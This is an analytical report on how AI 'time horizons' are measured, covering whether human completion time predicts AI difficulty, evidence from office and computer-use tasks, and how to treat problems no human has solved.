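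When a model nears the limit of a task suite, its 80% horizon can be estimated more precisely than its 50% horizon, because the suite has more tasks of that length. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7, so the upper limit was about twice the central estimate, compared with three times for the 50% horizon. Switching to 80% would therefore have kept TH1.1 usable for somewhat longer, but it would also have made the results more sensitive to slips on easy tasks and to hard tasks with human times that are too short.

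Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but benchmarks can't keep adding them indefinitely, according to a reply in the forum thread *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Collecting even an incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and the reply's writer expects the difficulty of collecting them to grow exponentially with task length. Most tasks that take people more than 16 hours also aren't fully self-contained, so a test that isolates them would resemble real work less closely.

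By September 2026, METR was also testing new systems in other ways. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The longer tasks that METR added to its horizon measurements in November extend the scale beyond TH1.1, but most of their human times are estimates. Errors in those estimates could inflate the new horizons in the same way, at greater lengths, unless METR corrects for them.

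## Checking whether human time predicts what AI finds hard

Time horizons are useful only in fields where AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, however accurately the human times are measured. On METR's software tasks, AI success rates fall on average as human time rises. Results from other kinds of work are mixed, and researchers still disagree about why success rates fall.

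### More steps, more chances to fail

A longer task may simply give an AI more chances to go wrong. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish 90% of ten-step tasks but only half of 69-step tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into exponential decay, the constant-failure-rate model that the Project Euler study later compared with METR's curve. If *h* is the AI's 50% horizon and *t* is the task's human time, the chance of success is

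*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an AI that passes 80% of one-hour tasks would pass 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as a hint that current agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

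The model's fixed ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons (log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32) gives a simple test.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 1.5 h | 0.23 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

All four systems fall below the predicted ratio, Opus 4.6 by the most. With a 12-hour half-life, Opus 4.6 should pass 99% of 15-minute tasks and 18% of 30-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve gives 91% and 37%, so Opus 4.6 fails more often than predicted on short tasks and less often on long ones.

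Measurement problems explain part of this gap. Opus 4.6's ratio rises to at least 0.22 if its failures on tasks under 15 minutes count as passes. Noise in the human times also lowers the ratio. But Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

People depart even more from the constant-failure-rate model. METR's baseliners succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. At 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, the model predicts a success rate of 0.4%, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord notes that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph may mix strong and weak baseliners.

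### Why the curve can't show the cause

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao shows that METR's curves can't support this conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

Suppose an AI has a half-life of 32 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within every task, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32 for each group alone. For the two groups together, the 50% horizon is 3.7 hours and the 80% horizon is 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The AI fails most of the hard tasks early on, and success then declines slowly because most of the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

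Zhao proves the point more generally. If METR's curve has an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, the AI's failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

Running the AI on each task several times can help test whether human time predicts difficulty. If the AI's failure rate is constant per hour of human time, it is as likely to pass a one-hour task on both of two attempts as to pass a two-hour version on one attempt, because both involve two hours' worth of risk. If it instead passes one-hour tasks on both attempts as often as it passes 90-minute tasks on one, risk grows faster than human time.

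Zhao found roughly this in METR's data. On the enlarged suite, the median system was about as likely to succeed twice at one-hour tasks as to succeed once at a 95-minute task. If Zhao's statistical assumptions hold, the 2025 results for the five strongest systems were inconsistent with a constant or falling failure rate. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the evidence in the newer data was no longer conclusive for any of the ten strongest systems.

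Even a clear link between human time and AI difficulty would have two possible explanations. An agent's mistakes may compound as it works, or long tasks may contain work that is harder for AI per minute. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths. METR's results don't confirm that AI fails on long tasks because they have more steps, though this is plausible. Human time can still work as a scale without a known mechanism, as long as it is reliably related to AI difficulty.

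### Converting human minutes into AI difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with

log(odds of success) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the AI's ability, *β* is a slope shared by all the systems, and *f* converts human time into AI difficulty. The estimate of *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but never turn downwards. If *f* were a straight line, the model would be the common-slope version of METR's.

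A second version gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value that *f* predicts, and related tasks share part of that variation. It also allows an AI's repeated attempts at one task to agree more often than independent attempts would. This matters because 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, whereas the common-slope model predicts about 60%.

The fitted conversion is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, AI systems find a 25-minute task in METR's suite only slightly harder than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

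One possible reason for the flat stretch is that people spend time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which can take up much of a short task. Differences in human time between short tasks may therefore come more from their instructions than from the work itself. Nobody has tested this explanation.

To test whether the bend was due to chance, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both of their versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, which combined four ways of scoring predictions with three ways of weighting tasks.

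The gains came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems the curves are nearly identical. The spline therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty about recent systems' horizons.

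### A horizon that behaves like an ability score

Nguyen and Fithian's model also produces an ability score, *α*, which is not measured in minutes. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a closer match than the spline's own time horizons gave.

This is because METR's model estimates an AI's ability from its results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. The model then converts ability into minutes along a straight line, which works well on average but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's "four minutes" for GPT-4 is therefore best understood as an ability score expressed in minutes, not as the task length at which GPT-4 passes half the tasks.

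This makes the overall trend more credible, since the rise in METR's chart closely follows a rise in ability to pass the suite's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But the match also suggests that the human times mainly provide the units for expressing ability. The two rises would not have matched if the conversion from ability to human time had curved more sharply. Horizons above 30 hours will depend on a part of that conversion that nobody has measured. It could be flat or much steeper there, and a straight-line model would not show either.

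### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any scale of this kind. One is predictiveness, or how well human time separates the tasks that AI passes from those it fails. When predictiveness is low, horizons exaggerate small improvements. For example, if the success rate falls by only two percentage points each time task length doubles, an AI that improves by four points at every length will quadruple its horizon.

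A scale has comparability if multiplying the horizon by a given factor means the same thing everywhere on it. For METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI difficulty well overall but poorly among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so comparability is poor.

Correcting for the bend would not give equal steps of capability. The two tenfold increases, from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 to 300, are gains of 27 and 270 in minutes, but they are equal in doublings. In log-odds of passing METR's tasks, the second gain is larger, but less than ten times as large. All three measures rank AI systems in the same order, and no test result can show which one measures capability itself.

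School exams have the same problem. A student who goes from 40 marks to 50 gains as many marks as one who goes from 85 to 95, but whether both learned the same amount of mathematics depends on the questions and on how "amount" is defined. Log-odds have a definite meaning for one set of tasks, since a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of passing each task by the same factor. Using them to measure general capability requires a further assumption about how those tasks relate to tasks outside the set.

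Evaluators can therefore use the scale to say which system is ahead and how much longer its tasks are at a 50% success rate. They have much weaker grounds for saying that AI capability doubled or that one release was a bigger advance than another. Claims that progress is speeding up also depend on the unit, because growth that is a straight line when measured in doublings is a steep curve when measured in minutes.

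### Video, office work and untidy tasks

Nguyen and Fithian report that in METR's own study of other fields, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng (2025) found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and doubted whether a time horizon was sound there. One possible reason is that the length of a video has little to do with how hard a question about it is. A person may have to watch a 40-minute recording to answer an easy question.

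*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test outside software. It collected answers from 41 language models to 6,648 work tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers passed.

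A tenfold increase in human completion time lowered AI's success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the job families, such as management or legal work, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

A time horizon is nearly meaningless on such a shallow curve. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues report, the 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, and raising the success rate from 60% to 66% makes every horizon ten times longer. They also report that the length of task done at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This growth seems faster than METR's trend mostly because the curve is shallow. Doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so the models' gain of 8 to 10 points a year produces several doublings.

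The curve may be shallow partly because of the method. The times are workers' estimates, and errors in them flatten the curve. The researchers also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which may have removed many long tasks that AI does badly. But random errors alone are unlikely to explain the shallowness. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is about five times as steep, so errors would have to make up around four fifths of the variation in the recorded times to account for the difference.

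Human time works better as a rough guide on computer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks in ordinary applications and websites, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes about two minutes.

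Those two results imply that success falls about as much with each doubling of task length as it does on METR's suite, but is far lower for tasks of the same length. A straight line between them puts the 50% horizon at about 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, has a 12-hour horizon on METR's software tasks, which is more than 40 times as long. The comparison is crude because the two versions of OSWorld differ in much more than task length, but it is consistent with the 40- to 100-fold gap METR found between software tasks and visual computer use.

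Within the new benchmark, human time predicts difficulty for agents less well. Agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, but they also often fail tasks that people find easy. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents rarely have trouble with individual clicks or writing code. Instead, they forget stated constraints, miss emails that arrive while they are working, guess instead of asking the user, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. A task can require agents to avoid all these mistakes even if a person could finish it quickly.

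Kwa and colleagues found that agents doing software work also struggle more in messy settings that lack clear feedback. METR adds that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Lee writes that the usual tests don't capture how workplace tasks depend on other tasks and people, how their goals may change along the way, or how colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

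Two tasks that each take a human an hour can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, because only one of them is tidy. A suite of only tidy tasks avoids this problem, but the time horizons measured on it apply only to tidy work. If real tasks also get messier as they get longer, AI success will fall faster with task length in real work than on the suite.

### Success rates inside AI companies

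AI companies can measure how agents do on work that their researchers delegate. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated at four to eight hours. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%. Human time has some predictive value here, and the drop in success between the two time bands in October is close to what METR's curve for Opus 4.6 would give.

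The kind of work matters at least as much as how long it takes a human. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives other success rates from the same report, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

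Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would explain part of the gap. But to explain all of it, they would have to be nearly 40 times shorter than the coding tasks, if success falls with length as it does between the two time bands. An evaluator who knew only a task's human time would miss a difference that large.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend give 80% horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October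 than forecasts implied.

The gap is real, though its size depends on the comparison. Naam's benchmark figures are horizons calculated by a rule from scores on a general index of AI capability, not measurements. But the longest 80% horizon on METR's January suite, 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is about 12 times as long as 16 minutes.

Much of the remaining gap may arise because the sources use different people's times. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, that difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges that experts may be up to ten times faster and rightly says that a tenfold difference would not close the gap. The rest could come from untidy work, since METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real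 work. Naam's criticism therefore applies less to METR's measurements than to people who treat them as forecasts of office work.

Naam's point about slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two time bands gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
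| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the 4.3 months that METR reported in January for systems released since 2023. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are extrapolations, since they lie far below the two bands, although October's happens to equal Naam's. An employer who needs reliable agents would care more about the slow growth at 80%, but OpenAI's data are fairly reassuring about METR's trend in 50% horizons.

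These success rates are still no substitute for results on a fixed set of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Success rates rise without any gain in ability if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate accordingly, but understate the gain if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents work alone.

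### What to check in a new field

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions for anyone who wants to express AI ability in an outside unit such as human time. The evidence above suggests a practical check for each:

1. Do the tasks represent the work that people care about? Evaluators should include some untidy tasks and report results on them separately.
2. Is one ability score per AI enough? If systems rank very differently on different kinds of work, as they might on video and code, each kind needs its own scale.
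3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task? Measured and estimated times should give similar curves, and all the times should describe people with the same amount of context.
4. Does human time predict AI success? It should do so within the field, and not only when evaluators compare two-minute tasks with two-hour ones.
5. Does each doubling of human time add about the same difficulty? If not, evaluators should say where on the scale it adds more or less.

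They propose two plots for the last two questions. One shows each task's AI difficulty against its human time, with a curve fitted to the points. As a benchmark, they draw the slope at which human time would account for half the variation in difficulty. A fitted curve much shallower than this is a warning that human time may predict difficulty poorly, and longer horizons mean little in any range where the curve is flat.

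The other plot has a line for each of several task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing the success rates of AI systems arranged by release date. Widely spaced lines mean that human time separates tasks that are easy for AI from those that are hard. On METR's suite, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly touch, so a system whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has hardly improved its success rate at any length.

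Both plots require results from many AI systems on the same tasks, including tasks that some systems pass and others fail. An evaluator with only one or two systems can still plot success against human time for each kind of work. If the curves are nearly flat, or very different from each other, the evaluator should report success rates instead of a time horizon. With more systems, ability scores can show the trend without converting it into hours.

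## Placing tasks that no human has completed

Human baselines, expert estimates and conversions from AI results all rely on people who finished the task itself or similar ones. During 2026, AI systems completed much work that no person had finished, including mathematical problems that had been open for decades. How much evaluators can say about how long such work would take a person depends on why no person has finished it.

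### Four reasons why nobody has finished

| Why no human has completed the task | Its human time |
|---|---|
| People could do it, but nobody has tried | Unknown |
| People have tried and failed | Bounded from below, if people can do it at all |
| It would outlast one person's career, though a team or several generations could do it | Undefined for one person |
| No unaided person could do it in any length of time | Undefined |

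A newly written month-long programming task usually has no measured human time because nobody has attempted it. The same is true of some open problems in mathematics. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and many of them never attracted much attention and eventually proved solvable with modest effort, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. How long a problem has been open is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

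Some questions may be entirely new. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its model answered, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A question nobody has asked might take a specialist ten minutes or ten years, and researchers can only estimate the time or pay someone to try.

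Evaluators also have to check that nobody has already done the task. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. People had already solved those problems, though presumably nobody had timed them.

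Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so a project that needs 200,000 hours has no completion time for any real individual. The hours a team spends on it are a different quantity, because specialists save one another years of study but also spend time explaining things and duplicating work. If the project splits into independent parts, then under METR's rule those parts count as separate, shorter tasks.

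The length of a project that spans generations also depends on how much inherited work one counts. An example is the search for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of M23, a group of about ten million permutations. Mathematicians solved the same problem for the other 25 "sporadic" groups between 1984 and 1989. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people solved it for M23. They relied on an algorithm from the 2010s that they call essential. Somebody starting in 1989 would have had to invent that algorithm too, which would have made the task much longer.

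More time doesn't help with tasks that unaided people cannot do. Nobody can react to a signal within a millisecond, for example, because human nerves are too slow. Showing that a task is beyond unaided people requires an argument like this one, because failed attempts alone can't show that the next person would also fail. It also requires a definition of "unaided". METR gives its baseliners a computer, which lets them do many calculations that nobody could do by hand.

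A task with no solution also has no human completion time, but no AI can complete it either, so it can't show whether AI has surpassed people.

### What failed attempts can show

Survival analysis can estimate how long a task takes by combining the times of people who finished with the censored times of those who stopped. If nobody finished, it gives only a lower limit on that time.

Suppose that people finish at a constant rate *r* per hour, and that they have worked *E* hours in all without success. The probability of this result is *e*^(−*rE*). It falls to 5% when *rE* equals ln 20, which is about 3. Evaluators can therefore rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. The mean completion time is 1/*r*, so its 95% lower limit is

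*E* / ln 20 ≈ *E*/3

If people have worked on a task for 300 hours without success, the lower limit on its completion time is 100 hours. There is no upper limit, because lower success rates make the failures more probable, and a rate of zero makes them certain. Those 300 hours of failure are consistent with a task that takes 200 hours, one that takes a century, and one that nobody can do.

METR's scale uses geometric means, which are 0.56 times the ordinary mean under this model. The lower limit is therefore 56 hours on METR's scale. People would have to fail at a task for about 160 hours to show that it is longer than any in METR's January 2026 suite, where the maximum was 30 hours, and for about 890 hours to show that it takes at least a working month.

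These limits assume that everyone who tried was capable of finishing. METR's human times are based only on people who succeed, and failed attempts give much less information about how long those people take. If half of all people can do a task, there is about a 6% chance that four people picked at random all can't. Five people therefore have to fail before evaluators can reject, with 95% confidence, the possibility that a capable person would finish almost immediately. If only one person in ten can do it, 29 people have to fail.

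Years of failed effort are even harder to interpret, because the same number of years can contain very different numbers of working hours. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* mentions Jake Boggan, who worked for 24 years on a conjecture that OpenAI's model then proved. If he worked full-time, that would be 48,000 hours, which gives a lower limit of 16,000 hours. At two hours a week, it would be about 2,400 hours, which gives a limit of 800. Neither limit is a completion time, since Boggan might have finished a week later or never.

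Adding up many people's hours causes further problems. Suppose that anyone needs ten hours to understand a task before they have any chance of solving it. If thirty people each give up after ten hours, their 300 hours show only that the task takes more than ten. If one person fails for 300 hours, only the last 290 count, and the lower limit is 107 hours. Person-years spent before an essential method existed are also not equivalent to those spent afterwards, as the M23 problem shows.

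Failures are also weaker evidence of a task's difficulty when everyone makes the same mistake. For years, people wondered where the National Security Agency got the "seed" numbers behind widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), human searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. An internal Claude model found in under half an hour that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

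If people had spent 9,000 hours testing phrases, the formula would have put the human time at 3,000 hours or more, even though the testing would have shown only that those phrases were wrong. Someone who suspected the clock might have finished in an afternoon. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced Claude's result, but confirming a known answer doesn't show how long it would take to find it.

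### Four ways to treat such tasks in the fit

Evaluators could handle these tasks in four ways when they calculate a time horizon.

| Treatment | Effect of an AI success | Effect of an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the task out | None | None |
| Set its human time to infinity | No finite horizon fits | None |
| Enter a lower bound | Raises the horizon by an amount that depends on further assumptions | Lowers it slightly, or not at all |
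| Infer AI difficulty from AI results | Raises the ability score, not a horizon in hours | Lowers the ability score |

The simplest treatment is to leave out tasks that no human has completed. Two AI systems with identical results on METR's suite then get the same time horizon, even if one has solved a hundred open problems outside it. This keeps the scale's units valid but gives AI systems no credit for doing what no human has done.

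Setting the human time to infinity looks like the natural way to give that credit. METR's curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

For any finite horizon *h* and any slope *β* above 0, the chance of success *p* falls to zero as the human time *t* goes to infinity, so a success on a task with infinite human time has zero likelihood. Fitting the curve means multiplying together the likelihoods of all the results, so one such success makes the whole product zero, however well the curve fits the other results. The product can stay above zero only if the horizon is infinite or the curve is flat, and a flat curve has no horizon because the AI does equally well at every task length. A failure on a task with infinite human time has a likelihood of 1, so any number of these failures would leave the horizon unchanged.

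Evaluators can avoid the zero by replacing infinity with a very large number, but the result then depends on which number they pick. On Claude Opus 4.6's curve, which has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.59, the chance of passing a task is about 0.3% if the task is rated at 100 working years and about 0.02% if it is rated at 10,000. A success would be one-fifteenth as likely under the second rating and would raise the estimated horizon more, but nobody has evidence for choosing between the two.

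A lower bound makes better use of what evaluators know. Suppose a task takes people at least 100 hours on METR's scale. Opus 4.6's curve gives a 22% chance of success at exactly 100 hours, so its chance on this task is at most 22%. Treating 100 hours as the task's actual length gives too little credit for a success and penalizes a failure too much.

To get a single likelihood, the evaluator has to assume how often tasks take much longer than the bound. If half of them take less than 200 hours, half of the rest less than 400, and so on, Opus 4.6's average chance of success is about 15%. If only 7% of the remaining tasks fall within each doubling, it is about 4%. Failed human attempts can't show which assumption is right, because they set no upper limit on how long a task takes. Entering a bound is defensible if evaluators report the horizon under several assumptions, but most of the information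 about very hard tasks would come from those assumptions.

The remaining option is to infer a task's difficulty for AI from AI results alone. This works for an open problem once some systems solve it and others don't. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* describes one such problem, which asks for large networks that avoid a particular property. A link in these networks can join more than two points. Epoch AI gave six systems four attempts each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it twice each. These results place the problem near the ability of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

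That difficulty is harder to convert into hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe calculating a horizon as inverting the conversion from human time to AI difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 6.4-hour horizon on METR's suite, which would make the hypergraph problem roughly a six-hour task. But the mathematician who contributed the problem guessed that an expert would need one to three months.

Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. On a task that takes people a working month, Gemini's curve gives about a 4% chance of success per attempt, and only about a 1% chance of two or more successes in four attempts. Either the mathematician's guess was too high, or mathematical difficulty converts into hours differently from software difficulty, and nobody can tell which without a human completion time.

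For harder tasks, no data support the conversion, because METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. A new problem might be five units of AI difficulty above a 30-hour task. If each unit multiplies human time by 2.26, the average in BRIDGE's fit to METR's tasks, the problem would take a person about 1,800 hours, or 11 working months. If the factor beyond 30 hours were 1.5, it would take about six weeks, and if it were 4, it would take 15 years. Extending the line would give a meaningless number of hours for a task that people can't do in any amount of time.

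### How open-problem benchmarks record human effort

The most developed attempt to estimate human effort on unsolved problems is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research problems whose solutions a computer program can check. In the pilot version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the mathematicians who contributed the 14 problems estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one. Their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving each problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

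Epoch AI's definition differs from METR's because Epoch AI asked how long the best person in the world for each problem would need. An ordinary specialist would presumably need longer, if they could solve it at all. The contributors warned that their guesses might be "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks the wide range of the guesses still carries some information. That seems fair for distinguishing a problem that would take a month from one that would take a decade, but the guesses seem too rough for fitting a curve.

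The M23 problem offers a partial check. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* lists 5–10 serious attempts and guesses that an expert would need 3–12 months. Huang and colleagues began their research at a workshop on 27–30 May 2026 and dated their paper 8 August, about ten weeks later. Full-time work by all six researchers would total about 14 person-months, and half-time work about seven. The half-time total is within the guessed range, but a team's combined time is not equivalent to the time one expert would need.

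It is also an AI-assisted time, because the team used Claude and ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies. In the *FrontierMath* change log, Epoch AI first listed the problem as solved by humans and quoted one team member who thought it practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. As more mathematicians work this way, unaided completion times for research problems will become rare.

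Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, doubts that solving time is a good way to think about difficulty. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt says that the best students get about an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, while a professional mathematician might take longer because they are less motivated than a contestant and have more techniques to try from their research. Litt also knows of mathematicians who are better than Litt overall but probably couldn't prove Litt's theorems as quickly as Litt did. An estimate of how long "an expert" would take therefore depends heavily on which expert one imagines.

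Judging difficulty after the solution is known risks what Litt describes as moving the goalposts, because people can look at a model's proof and decide that the problem wasn't so hard. The hypergraph problem shows why recording a judgement beforehand matters. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the problem came from a 2019 paper by two mathematicians who had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Its contributor had rated it "moderately interesting" beforehand and later called the AI's solution exciting. Four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark after concluding in hindsight that it had never met the minimum standard of notability. That conclusion may be correct, but readers could not judge the change without the earlier rating.

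By July 2026, the benchmark had grown to 50 problems and relied mainly on notability. To enter even the lowest of its four tiers, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. These criteria, set out in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, rule out problems that nobody has tried, but they don't determine a human completion time, because two teams might have worked for a week or for a decade.

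Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 10% of the benchmark's problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution. If 40% had none, an AI would have to solve 83% of the rest to reach 50% overall. An AI's failure on a problem is also hard to interpret, because the problem may be impossible for anyone to solve. Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it, because a later system could look up the answer, so it doesn't publish percentage scores.

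Another benchmark, *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, selected partly by age, views and votes. It does not estimate hours of human effort, and views are weak evidence of effort. If a thousand people each spent ten seconds on a question, their total would be less than three hours, and the constant-rate lower limit would be under one hour.

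### The results of 2026 and the problem of selection

The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, had been open for nearly 90 years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives 88 hours for OpenAI's solution and another 17 for formalising and verifying it. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents took part. If they all ran throughout, that makes roughly 880,000 agent-hours, but none of these figures is a human completion time.

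People had tried and failed, so the human time has a lower limit, but nobody knows how much work was left by 2026. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians were already getting close to a solution, and Martin Hairer said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved. People working without AI might have needed another year or another twenty. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem, so it also had a hint of what was possible.

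Nobody can now measure how long a human would have taken to solve the problem, because any specialist who attempts it can read the published solution or learn which approach worked. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that the equations can also break down without an outside force, but they relied heavily on AI.

Historical ciphers are also hard to place. AFP reported in October 2026 that an engineer, Carter Church, had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Because Church used AI, his six hours aren't a baseline under METR's rules. The general's staff could presumably read the letter quickly with the key, but breaking it without the key is a different task. The human time for that task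 is unknown if few people had tried it, but many failed attempts would set a lower bound.

OpenAI's October release came closer to giving a success rate for open problems. The company had posed about 4,000 of them to an unreleased model and published results on 372, or 9.3%. According to thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, most attempts used a single prompt, which told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open. That instruction may have mattered, because in Epoch AI's pilot tests earlier models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up.

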